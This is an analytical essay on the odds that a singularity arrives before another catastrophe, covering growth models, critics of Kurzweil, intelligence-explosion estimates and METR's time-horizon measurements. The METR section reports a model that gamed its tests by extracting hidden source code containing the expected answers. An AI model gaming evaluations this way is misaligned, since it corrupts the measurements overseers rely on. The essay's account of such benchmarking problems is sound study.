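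He thought the nuclear danger had increased. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire, and a donor that had provided about 45 percent of the funding for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn. In his book he had rated the existential risk from nuclear war fairly low because scientists knew of no way a war with existing arsenals would lead to extinction, but he now expected the arsenals to grow.

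The news on pandemics was mixed. Governments had handled Covid badly and spent little afterwards on preparing for the next pandemic. But scientists had produced several vaccines within a year, when most experts had expected it to take at least two. Ord was also hopeful about sequencing machines that can detect an unknown germ in waste water, and about cleaner indoor air, because both work against new diseases as well as familiar ones.

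### Wars that stop research without ending it

A nuclear war could stop AI research for decades and still leave billions of people alive. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion, mostly through famine after smoke from burning cities blocked the sunlight. Other modellers expect much less soot and a milder effect. Even by Xia's estimate, around three billion of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people could survive.

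The effect of interruptions on the date of the singularity can be estimated. Suppose that AI needs T years of research, that interruptions happen at a rate of r per year of research, and that each one costs D years. The average wait is then

T(1 + rD).

If nuclear wars that kill ten million people occur at the experts' rate of 0.24 percent a year, and each one stops research for fifty years, rD is only 0.12. A wait of fifty years then becomes 56 on average, and a wait of three hundred becomes 336. The fifty-year stop is a pessimistic assumption, since the Second World War killed many more than ten million people and sped up the development of computers. The actual wait could differ widely from these averages because each interruption lasts for decades. The chance of no interruption is about 89 percent over fifty years of research but only about 49 percent over three hundred.

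Interruptions matter more if a damaged society is easier to destroy. Mandel describes such a "slump" as a delay in technical progress long enough for humanity to meet a danger it is not prepared for. If the non-AI hazard, normally 0.07 percent a year, were ten times as high during the fifty years of recovery, about 30 percent of collapses would end in a permanent catastrophe. With collapses at 0.24 percent a year, this would double the yearly hazard by adding another 0.07 percentage points. The tenfold increase is only an illustration, but it shows how a critic could make Prinz's case much stronger without claiming that any single war would kill everyone.

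There is little evidence about how well an industrial society would recover. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that communities in southern Africa thrived both before and after the eruption of the Toba supervolcano 74,000 years ago, but those communities had no power grids or factories to rebuild. Germany and Japan recovered quickly after 1945, with trade and aid from countries that had escaped much of the damage. After a worldwide collapse, nobody could provide that help. In the Americas, epidemics brought by Europeans killed 90 percent of the Indigenous population by one estimate, and the survivors faced conquest before their societies could recover.

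AI research might also take longer to recover than the rest of the economy, because a few companies make the chips it needs. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes most of the world's most advanced chips, largely in Taiwan. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. Both depend on specialised suppliers in many countries. A war over Taiwan could therefore cut off the supply of new AI chips for years, even if it killed far fewer than ten million people and did little damage elsewhere.

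Losing the factories in such a war would not immediately end the research, since existing chips would keep working. If Forethought's software explosion is possible, researchers who were already close might finish with the computers they had. If it isn't possible, or the researchers weren't close, the loss would delay the singularity by at least the time needed to build new factories and train people to run them.

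### How AI could raise the other hazards

The simple model treats the singularity and the catastrophe as independent. Nielsen, a physicist, argues that they are linked, because a machine that speeds up science will also speed up the discovery of weapons. Defences may not keep up, since they often require whole societies to act together, and institutions change more slowly than technology. He compares the problem to fire, which anyone can start with a match but which is much harder to prevent. As of 2014, the United States spent more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, on buildings, equipment and inspection.

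Nielsen's main example is biological design. The Arc Institute trained its Evo 2 model on genetic sequences from about 128,000 genomes but left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, so the model is very bad at generating viruses that infect people. But the institute released the model openly, and Nielsen thinks others could almost certainly undo the effect of this exclusion with further training. Some would have good reasons to try, because gene therapies use viruses that can enter human cells and avoid the immune system. He concludes that a deep understanding of biology can always be used for harm as well as good, so designers cannot remove the danger and keep the benefits.

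Ord describes a different route, the spread of expertise. Very few people want to cause a catastrophic pandemic, but the more people are able to, the more likely it is that one of them will want to. He thinks language models speed up this spread, although it was happening without them.

According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, experts in a recent survey by the Forecasting Research Institute thought that AI could raise the yearly probability of an epidemic from 0.3 to 1.5 percent. This is a second-hand account of expert opinion, and very few epidemics would threaten civilization.

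If AI raised the risk of an existential pandemic by the same factor of five, the effect on the timing argument would be large. Ord's estimate of one in thirty for engineered pandemics is about 0.034 percent a year. Multiplying it by five would raise the total non-AI hazard from 0.07 to about 0.2 percent a year, and the chance of a catastrophe within three centuries from 19 to 46 percent. This probably overstates the change, because Ord was estimating risk over a century and may already have allowed for some help from AI.

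However, the higher hazard is also a reason to reconsider the length of the wait. An AI that makes pandemics five times as likely can already do some of the work of skilled biologists, so human-level AI is probably closer than Chalmers's slowest estimate implies. Over twenty years, the higher hazard lowers the chance of survival only from about 99 to 96 percent. It would favour Prinz if AI became good enough to help design diseases and then stopped improving for centuries.

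In that case people would also have time to build defences. If those defences took twenty years to bring the pandemic risk back to its earlier level, the extra risk would total less than 3 percentage points, however much later the singularity arrived.

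## 2005 to 2026: the case that research is too slow, and the replies

Ord's estimates imply a 0.07 percent chance per year of a catastrophe from dangers other than AI. At that rate, a catastrophe is likely to come first only if the singularity is more than about a thousand years away. Several writers have argued that research is slow, mostly in answer to Ray Kurzweil, who holds that technology speeds up at a predictable rate and puts the singularity in 2045. Some of his critics think human-level AI is a long way off. Others expect it within decades but think it will improve only gradually from there, which gives much less reason to expect a catastrophe first.

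### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) set out the theory that his book *The Singularity Is Near* made famous four years later. He argued that the rate of progress grows exponentially because engineers use the best tools of one period to make the tools of the next. Success also attracts money, which adds a second layer of growth. Each method eventually reaches its limits, and another replaces it. He counted Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, as the fifth such method in computing, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected it to end by 2019 and another method to replace it.

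His main evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The computing speed $1,000 could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He concluded that the pace of technical progress as a whole doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

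Kurzweil seems to get that total by applying the rate of progress at the end of each decade to the whole decade, which gives 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 and so on up to 1,024), or about 20,500 years. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800. The same method affects his nearer dates. When a Nobel laureate said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil answered that a century of progress would take only 25 calendar years. With smooth growth, 25 years bring only 67 years' worth of progress, and a century's worth takes 30 years.

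*How Much Progress?*, a blog post from Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP, calculates that the 20,000-year claim requires progress to grow by 7 percent a year. The post argues that Kurzweil must be wildly wrong if progress has something to do with human knowledge, understanding or well-being. The objection is serious because Kurzweil measures computers but draws conclusions about technology in general, which has no agreed unit of measurement.

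In his book and in *So what is the singularity?*, a dialogue he wrote to explain it, Kurzweil (2005) expected human-level AI by the end of the 2020s and the singularity in 2045. Like Vinge, he had to choose which level of machine intelligence matters. He picked 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

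The earlier date depends on forecasts for both hardware and software. Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 10^16 calculations a second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by 2020. A good graphics card at that price in 2020 performed about 3 × 10^13 calculations a second at ordinary precision, about 300 times less. If the price of computing halved every year, this shortfall would mean a delay of about eight years.

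For the software, he relied on brain science. The resolution of brain scanning was doubling roughly every year, IBM was building a simulation of 10,000 cortical neurons, and he thought it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, 1.6 million times as many as IBM planned to simulate. If the number simulated doubled every year, it would reach 16 billion in about 21 years, which fits his forecast. But this calculation assumes that a simulation with enough neurons will behave like a brain, and the difficult part is knowing how the neurons connect and what each one does. In 2024 neuroscientists published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, but they have no comparable map of a human brain.

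### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the software forecast in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), an article in *MIT Technology Review*. They allowed that a singularity might happen one day but thought it would be "a very long time coming". They argued that faster computers are useless without the right software, and that nobody can write that software without a deep scientific understanding of how people think. Kurzweil's timetable therefore requires brain science to accelerate enormously.

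Allen and Greaves saw no sign that it would. Breakthroughs in a science like this arrive unpredictably, after long periods of slow laboratory work, and sometimes force researchers to reconsider what seemed settled. They also claimed that deeper understanding makes the next step harder, because researchers need ever more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories. They called this the "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their example of the brain, where closer study keeps revealing more variation between neurons.

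AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lays out the argument step by step and identifies three routes to the software: understanding the brain, duplicating a brain without fully understanding it, and building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves have to show that all three are slow, which is hard to do. If each route had only a 20 percent chance of succeeding by 2045, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. AI Impacts also notes that Allen and Greaves measured neither how fast the research was moving nor how far it had to go, and even slow progress may reach a distant goal by a given date.

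Kurzweil (2011) replied within days in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and appeared not to have read the book. He also argued that the brain can't be as irregular as Allen and Greaves supposed, because its design has to fit into the genome, which he thought would compress to about 50 million bytes. This limits how much information the design contains, but a short description can still produce something very hard to understand. For example, people have been studying Go for more than two thousand years, even though its rules fit on a page.

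Allen and Greaves were right about the brain but wrong to treat understanding it as the main obstacle. AI has advanced by training large neural networks on text and images, and the engineers who train them understand neither the brain nor, in much detail, the networks. Chalmers had suggested this possibility in his reply to Aleksander. On building AI from scratch, Allen and Greaves mostly extended to computer science what they had said about neuroscience, and here they had the least evidence.

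In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the novelist Ramez Naam, who also taught at Singularity University, gave a more practical reason to expect a long wait. He thought almost nobody had an incentive to build human-level AI, so very little work on it was going on. That may have been true when he wrote it, but the largest technology companies now compete to build human-level AI. Forecasts based on how much people want a technology can go out of date much faster than those based on how hard it is to build.

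### What steady progress costs

Economists have measured something like the complexity brake in other fields. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) splits growth into two factors, the number of researchers and the progress each one achieves. If ideas were as easy to find as ever, a constant number of researchers could keep a technology improving by the same percentage every year.

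The density of transistors on computer chips rose by about 35 percent a year for nearly half a century, but keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity, or progress per researcher, fell by an average of 6.8 percent a year. In their working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) report that it fell by about 5 percent a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85 percent of the companies they examined.

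Kurzweil might answer that single methods always run out and that new ones replace them. Bloom and his co-authors tested this on the whole American economy, which includes new industries as well as old ones. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen by a factor of 23, measured as the number of researchers that research spending could hire at the wages of highly educated men. Productivity growth has not risen and has recently slowed, so progress per researcher has fallen by a factor of 41.

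This is a problem for the claim that technology as a whole speeds up by itself. It is less of a problem for Kurzweil's computing curves, since his law already includes growing resources as one of their causes. But those resources have to keep growing. At the same rate of increase, another 43 years of Moore's law would take more than 300 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and the world will not have enough people with the right education. Advocates of an intelligence explosion agree, and expect machines to make up the shortage.

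### The condition for acceleration

The disagreement fits into one equation. Let A be the level of a technology, such as the efficiency of AI software, and let S be the amount of research effort. Suppose that the yearly growth rate of A is proportional to

S^λ · A^(−β).

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how effective extra research is. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling them increases progress by only 41 percent, perhaps because many of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Each time the technology doubles, the same researchers make progress 13 percent more slowly if β is 0.2, and half as fast if β is 1. Thorstad quotes a similar formula from Bostrom, who divides "optimization power", the effort put into improving a system, by "recalcitrance", how hard the system is to improve.

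The figures for Moore's law give a rough value for β. If λ is 1, research productivity falls by β percent whenever chip density rises by 1 percent, so β is 6.8/35, or about 0.19. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling would then have taken 14 percent longer than the one before. If the first had taken two years, ten would have taken nearly 40 years instead of 20.

Now suppose that AI does the research, and that twice as good an AI amounts to twice as much effort. S then grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to

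A^(λ−β).

Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. When λ − β is 0.2, each doubling takes about 13 percent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes one unit of time, the total is 1 + 0.87 + 0.76 and so on, which stays below about 7.7 units even with infinitely many doublings. When λ − β is −0.2, each doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the last, and the total grows without limit. In the table, the first doubling takes one year, and ten doublings amount to about a thousandfold improvement.

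| λ − β | Each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings | Endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% shorter | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 0.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 years | 7.7 years |
| 0 | the same | 10 years | never |
| −0.2 | 15% longer | 20 years | never |
| −0.5 | 41% longer | 75 years | never |

Critics often cite Bloom and his co-authors against the singularity, but the paper's figures for chips support the case for it. Because λ, at 1, is much larger than β, at 0.19, Moore's law would have accelerated if better chips had supplied researchers in proportion to their density, despite the eighteenfold fall in progress per researcher. The result is the opposite for the whole economy. If American productivity grew by about 2 percent a year over seventy years, it rose fourfold while progress per researcher fell by a factor of 41, which makes β about 2.7, larger than any plausible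 λ. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore can't settle the question until someone measures how much harder they get in AI research.

### Objections to a runaway

The computer scientist Toby Walsh and the philosopher David Thorstad doubt that AI would accelerate in this way. Walsh gives six arguments in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), and Thorstad gives five in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025). Walsh still predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, and Thorstad grants human-level AI for the sake of argument.

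Thorstad argues that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks anyone who proposes growth like this has to explain why it would last, since many quantities grow explosively for a while and then level off, as the human population did when it fell behind von Foerster's curve. For this reason, he is not persuaded by Chalmers's example of Alan Turing, who differed only slightly from an average person but could design a computer, while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single data point from the beginning of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer,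 so intelligence differs from the ability to design intelligent machines.

In terms of the equation, this would mean that S does not grow in proportion to A. Walsh makes two arguments for the same conclusion. First, he argues that greater speed does not necessarily produce better research, adapting Vinge's remark that a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. Second, he distinguishes being good at a task from being good at improving oneself. He noted that neural networks had become much better at recognizing speech, but that people, not the networks, had improved the learning method. This observation is now dated, because language models write and test code for AI research, but it was correct in 2016 and the distinction still matters.

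The model can also allow for a weaker link between A and S. If research effort grows only as A^γ, progress accelerates when λγ is greater than β. If λ is 1 and γ (gamma) is 0.5, β must be below 0.5. Thorstad thinks the link is much weaker than that. He cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in performance. If research ability behaved the same way, it would grow only with the logarithm of A, and progress would slow for any β above zero. Thorstad makes a similar point with Moore's law. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

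However, the result depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, since each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Walsh himself notes that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. Thorstad invites his opponents to propose a better measure. For the timing question, the natural measure is how much research a system gets done.

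Thorstad's argument about β is easier to test. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the remaining fish are harder and harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. He argues that AI researchers would face the same decline because the difficulty lies in the problem, not in the researcher. He is right, but the equation already includes this difficulty, as do the growth models of Roodman and Davidson, which he cites. Those models still produce explosive growth when enough researchers are added.

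Naam suspected that a mind twice as intelligent is more than twice as hard to create, and that the difficulty might rise with the square of the intelligence or faster. Suppose it rises with the square, and a team of intelligence 1 can design a machine of intelligence 2. In the same time, that machine can design one of intelligence 2.83, which can design one of 3.36, and the series approaches a limit of 4. This assumes that each machine is designed from scratch. If each one only has to improve on the previous design, the difficulty is the difference between the two squares, and the series runs 2, 3.46, 5.08, 6.79 and rises without limit, by almost two units a round. The second version is closer to how research works, and it gives steady growth rather than an explosion.

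Walsh and Thorstad also argue that growth must run into limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, denser circuits overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Some problems would be too hard for any machine. If a puzzle with n pieces takes 2^n steps, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only ten more pieces in the same time. Growth must therefore level off somewhere, but not necessarily near human intelligence. Walsh concedes that there is no reason to suppose people are close to the limit, though he also sees little reason to assume it lies far above them.

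### Estimates for AI research

Defenders of the intelligence explosion have tried to measure the two exponents for AI software. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson published *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* through Forethought. They define r as the number of times software doubles when the research effort behind it doubles. In the equation above, r is λ/β, so progress accelerates if r is greater than 1.

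The best data came from image recognition, where the research group Epoch AI had compared the growth in the number of researchers with the fall in the computing power needed to reach a given accuracy. It estimated r at about 1.4. With λ at 1, an r of 1.4 makes each doubling 18 percent shorter than the last. Davidson then raised the estimate because researchers find new abilities as well as ways to produce old ones with less computing power, and lowered it because some of the progress came from the supply of computing power, which had been growing along with the number of researchers.

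In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a 2025 paper with Tom Houlden, his central estimate is 1.2, within a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, with λ still at 1, each doubling is 11 percent shorter than the last, and a thousandfold improvement that begins with a one-year doubling takes 6.3 years. At 3.6 it takes two and a half years. At 0.4 each doubling takes almost three times as long as the last, so the fifth doubling alone would take 64 years. The evidence is therefore compatible with both an explosion and near stagnation, and Davidson and Houlden draw moderate conclusions. They give about a 60 percent chance that automated research would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would fit in more than ten.

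AI could also speed up research without an explosion. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, also of Forethought, consider what happens if companies keep buying chips and improving software. They calculated that the total thinking done by AI was growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. If that continues until AI matches human researchers, the world's research effort would jump, and they think a century of technological progress could follow within a decade. This speedup does not require λ to be greater than β. When research effort grows by n percent a year because someone pays for it, progress settles at a rate of λn/β, so much faster growth in effort produces much faster progress for as long as the money and electricity last.

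Their argument is a more direct reply to Bloom and his co-authors than an intelligence explosion is. If each new idea takes more research, AI might supply the extra research for a few decades, even if every measure of research productivity keeps falling. A clear weakness is that the same companies can't increase their spending severalfold every year for very long.

### Whether chips and experiments set the pace

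The most important objection to these estimates is that research needs more than thinking. Thorstad takes his version of it from Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit but the last tenth can't be sped up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. In AI research, the part that can't be sped up may be experiments. A researcher with an idea for a better training method has to train a model to find out whether it works, and that takes chips and time. A million automated researchers sharing one laboratory's chips would have plenty of ideas but would wait a very long time to test them.

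Economists describe this with a formula that combines two inputs. Let L be the amount of thinking and K the computing power available for experiments, both equal to 1 at the start. Research effort is then

S = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, each input needs the other. With K fixed at 1, even infinite thinking can raise S to no more than 2^(−1/ρ). If ρ is −1, the limit is 2, and AI researchers could never do more than double the pace. If ρ is −0.2, the limit is 32. Once S approaches its limit it stops growing, and progress slows again because ideas are still getting harder to find.

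When ρ is zero, the formula becomes S = √(LK), which has no ceiling, but λ counts for only half as much if the chips stay the same. Progress then accelerates only if λ/2 is greater than β, so r must be above 2 when it is measured with computing power growing alongside the researchers. Davidson's central estimate of 1.2 already includes some correction for this, so it can't be compared directly with 2, but it is close enough to 1 that the size of the correction matters.

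Davidson answered the objection in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He argues that economists have mostly estimated ρ from ordinary industries, where the inputs changed far less than they would in a software intelligence explosion. Better researchers would also waste fewer experiments, because they could choose more promising ideas, test them on small models and stop failures early. More efficient software would let the same chips run more experiments. As historical evidence, he points out that the computing power used to train the largest models has grown so fast that laboratories can run fewer full-scale experiments than they once could, yet software improvements have not slowed.

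That evidence is suggestive, but the number of researchers and total computing power both rose during the period, so it does not show what would happen if only the thinking increased. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this effect in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They found that thinking could replace computing power fairly easily if they counted all computing power for research equally, but that neither could replace the other if they assumed that useful experiments have to grow with the size of the largest models. Four companies over ten years provide too little data to choose between these results.

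The dispute is largely about whether improvements found in small experiments also work in large models. If they usually do, automated researchers can make a great deal of progress with existing chips. But some methods show their advantage only at large scale, and others lose it there. If such cases are common, AI progress will have to wait for new data centres and chip factories. Growth would still be fast by historical standards, but it would depend on supply chains that a war could cut.

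### Late arrival and slow growth

The wait for the singularity has two parts, the years until human-level AI exists and the years it then takes to improve far beyond people. Aaronson, Allen and Greaves argued that the first part is long. Walsh, Thorstad and the economists who worry about chips argue mainly about the second, as does Naam when he doubts that AI would take off quickly. Arguments about the second part are not enough on their own to defend Prinz's suggestion that humanity may destroy itself first.

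The second part is often short even when growth is much slower than an explosion. Thorstad points out that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would increase a thousandfold in twenty years. At a hazard of 0.07 percent a year, those twenty years add 1.4 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. If intelligence grew by only 2 percent a year, the same increase would take almost 350 years, and the chance of a catastrophe in that time would be about 22 percent.

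Even if the second part lasts for centuries, the danger during it would differ from the one Ord estimated, because human-level AI would already exist. Suppose superintelligence is 300 years away. If human-level AI takes all 300 years and superintelligence follows at once, a steady hazard of 0.07 percent a year gives a 19 percent chance that a catastrophe comes first. If human-level AI takes only 30 years and superintelligence takes another 270, the chance depends on how people use AI in between. It falls to 11 percent if AI halves the hazard by helping people detect epidemics, design vaccines and monitor treaties, and rises to 44 percent if AI triples the hazard by helping them make weapons.

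Slow arrival has no such ambiguity, because it leaves people exposed to existing dangers for longer without adding a new technology that might reduce them. This holds only if the rest of science does not change the level of danger much in the meantime, which is doubtful over centuries but reasonable over a few decades.

Walsh's strongest arguments point to another outcome, in which machines become somewhat more intelligent than people and then stop improving. There would be no singularity, but a catastrophe would not be the reason. Good's claim that survival requires an ultraintelligent machine would then matter a great deal, because people would have to rely on the machines they had. Those machines might be enough, since detecting a new virus or deflecting an asteroid does not obviously require a mind as far above ours as ours is above a mouse's.

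## 2019 to 2026: what measurements of AI progress show

Chalmers, Aaronson and Kurzweil had no scale for measuring how far AI was from human level, so their dates were largely guesses. Researchers now have several. These show progress fast enough to make a wait of centuries look unlikely, but they mostly cover tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong. Much of the disagreement in 2026 is about how far success on those tasks carries over to the rest of a researcher's work.

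### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests how much AI systems can do on their own. It expresses a system's ability as a time horizon, a measure that Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR assembles self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. The current set has 228.
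2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The average of their successful times is the length of the task.
3. The AI system attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve that gives the system's chance of success for each length of task, and finds the length at which the chance is 50 percent.

The curve can be written as

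p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 percent time horizon, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not the time the system spends working on it, which is usually several times shorter. A system can also be unreliable on tasks shorter than its horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic released in February 2026, a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours but an 80 percent horizon of 70 minutes. Those two values make b about 0.6. On that curve, the model would still fail about one in 18 of the tasks that take a person six minutes.

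The table gives the 50 percent horizons of five models that were at or near the front of the field when they were released. The first three values come from the table METR (2026) published in January, before it corrected a statistical mistake in March. The last two include the correction.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
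| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 hours |

Since 2019, the longest horizon has doubled about every 196 days. In METR's January figures, the doubling time is 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 3.6 at the 196-day rate and 17 at the 89-day rate.

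Suppose that the horizon is now 16 hours and that human-level AI requires a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. The horizon would have to double seven more times, which would take 20 months at the faster rate and nearly four years at the slower one. Nobody knows whether 2,000 hours is the right target. A target ten times as long would add ten months at the faster rate and 21 months at the slower one.

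### Why long horizons are unreliable

In May 2026, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, and it warned that measurements above that length are unreliable. Long tasks are expensive to test on people. In January, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. The best models also succeed at most of the tasks, so very few are hard enough to measure the limit of their ability.

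The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR switched to its current task set, which kept much of the old one, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

Cheating is a newer problem. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it often exploited faults in the tests, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts those attempts as failures, 71 hours (with a confidence range of 13 to 11,400 hours) if it discards them, and over 270 hours if it counts them as successes. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, equivalent to a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

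METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while above thirty minutes the difficulty rises steadily. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the rise from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell between two and thirty minutes, so it overstates how much AI improved in those two years, and the later rise is better evidence of progress.

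The people METR hires are new to each task, as a freelance contractor would be, and someone who already knows the project could often finish much sooner. METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work, with clear instructions, a definite criterion of success, and no dependence on earlier conversations with colleagues. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons differed greatly. It also found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program checks it.

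In November METR published a new set of tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR to use, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Even so, some abilities were still growing exponentially.

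Developers can train a model on mathematics or programming by letting it try a problem many times and rewarding the attempts that a computer marks correct. They can't easily do that for choosing a research direction, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was right. If human-level AI depends on such choices, extrapolating the time horizon gives too early a date for it.

### The capabilities index

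Epoch AI, the research group that measured returns to research in image recognition, combines scores from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that models that were given different tests can be compared. The highest score was about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The highest score therefore rose by about 10 points a year over the first interval and 16 over the second.

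The points have no natural meaning, but they can be compared with time horizons. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. At 16 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months. This agrees with METR's figures, but the agreement is only weak confirmation because both measures depend heavily on programming tasks.

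Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several metrics and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none in WeirdML V2, a test of machine learning on unusual problems, although it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

### Whether AI speeds up AI research

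Good's intelligence explosion requires AI to improve quickly and to contribute to its own improvement. The most careful early test of this contribution was a controlled trial that METR ran in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools. The programmers expected the tools to save them 24 percent of their time and afterwards believed they had saved 20 percent, but they took 19 percent longer with the tools.

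METR later repeated the experiment with newer tools. The results suggested a speedup, but many programmers held back tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI, so the experiment tended to miss the tasks on which AI helped most. The first trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but it still shows that people can be wrong about whether AI makes them faster.

Much of the evidence since then comes from AI companies reporting on themselves. Anthropic said that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but admitted that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings, and people still supervised the work.

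In August Anthropic had said that its models had not reached a threshold it had set, at which AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. AI can lead many projects without doubling the pace of research if those projects are easy or if the most important ones still have to wait for people. METR (2026) had already criticized the company's reasoning in May, writing that Anthropic's survey of its own staff provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and partly because people answer such questions poorly.

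Anthropic then let METR's researchers investigate at the company from 12 August to 29 October, with access to interviews and unpublished test scores. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the strongest evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If progress is twice as fast, AI alone would therefore make it about 1.8 times as fast.

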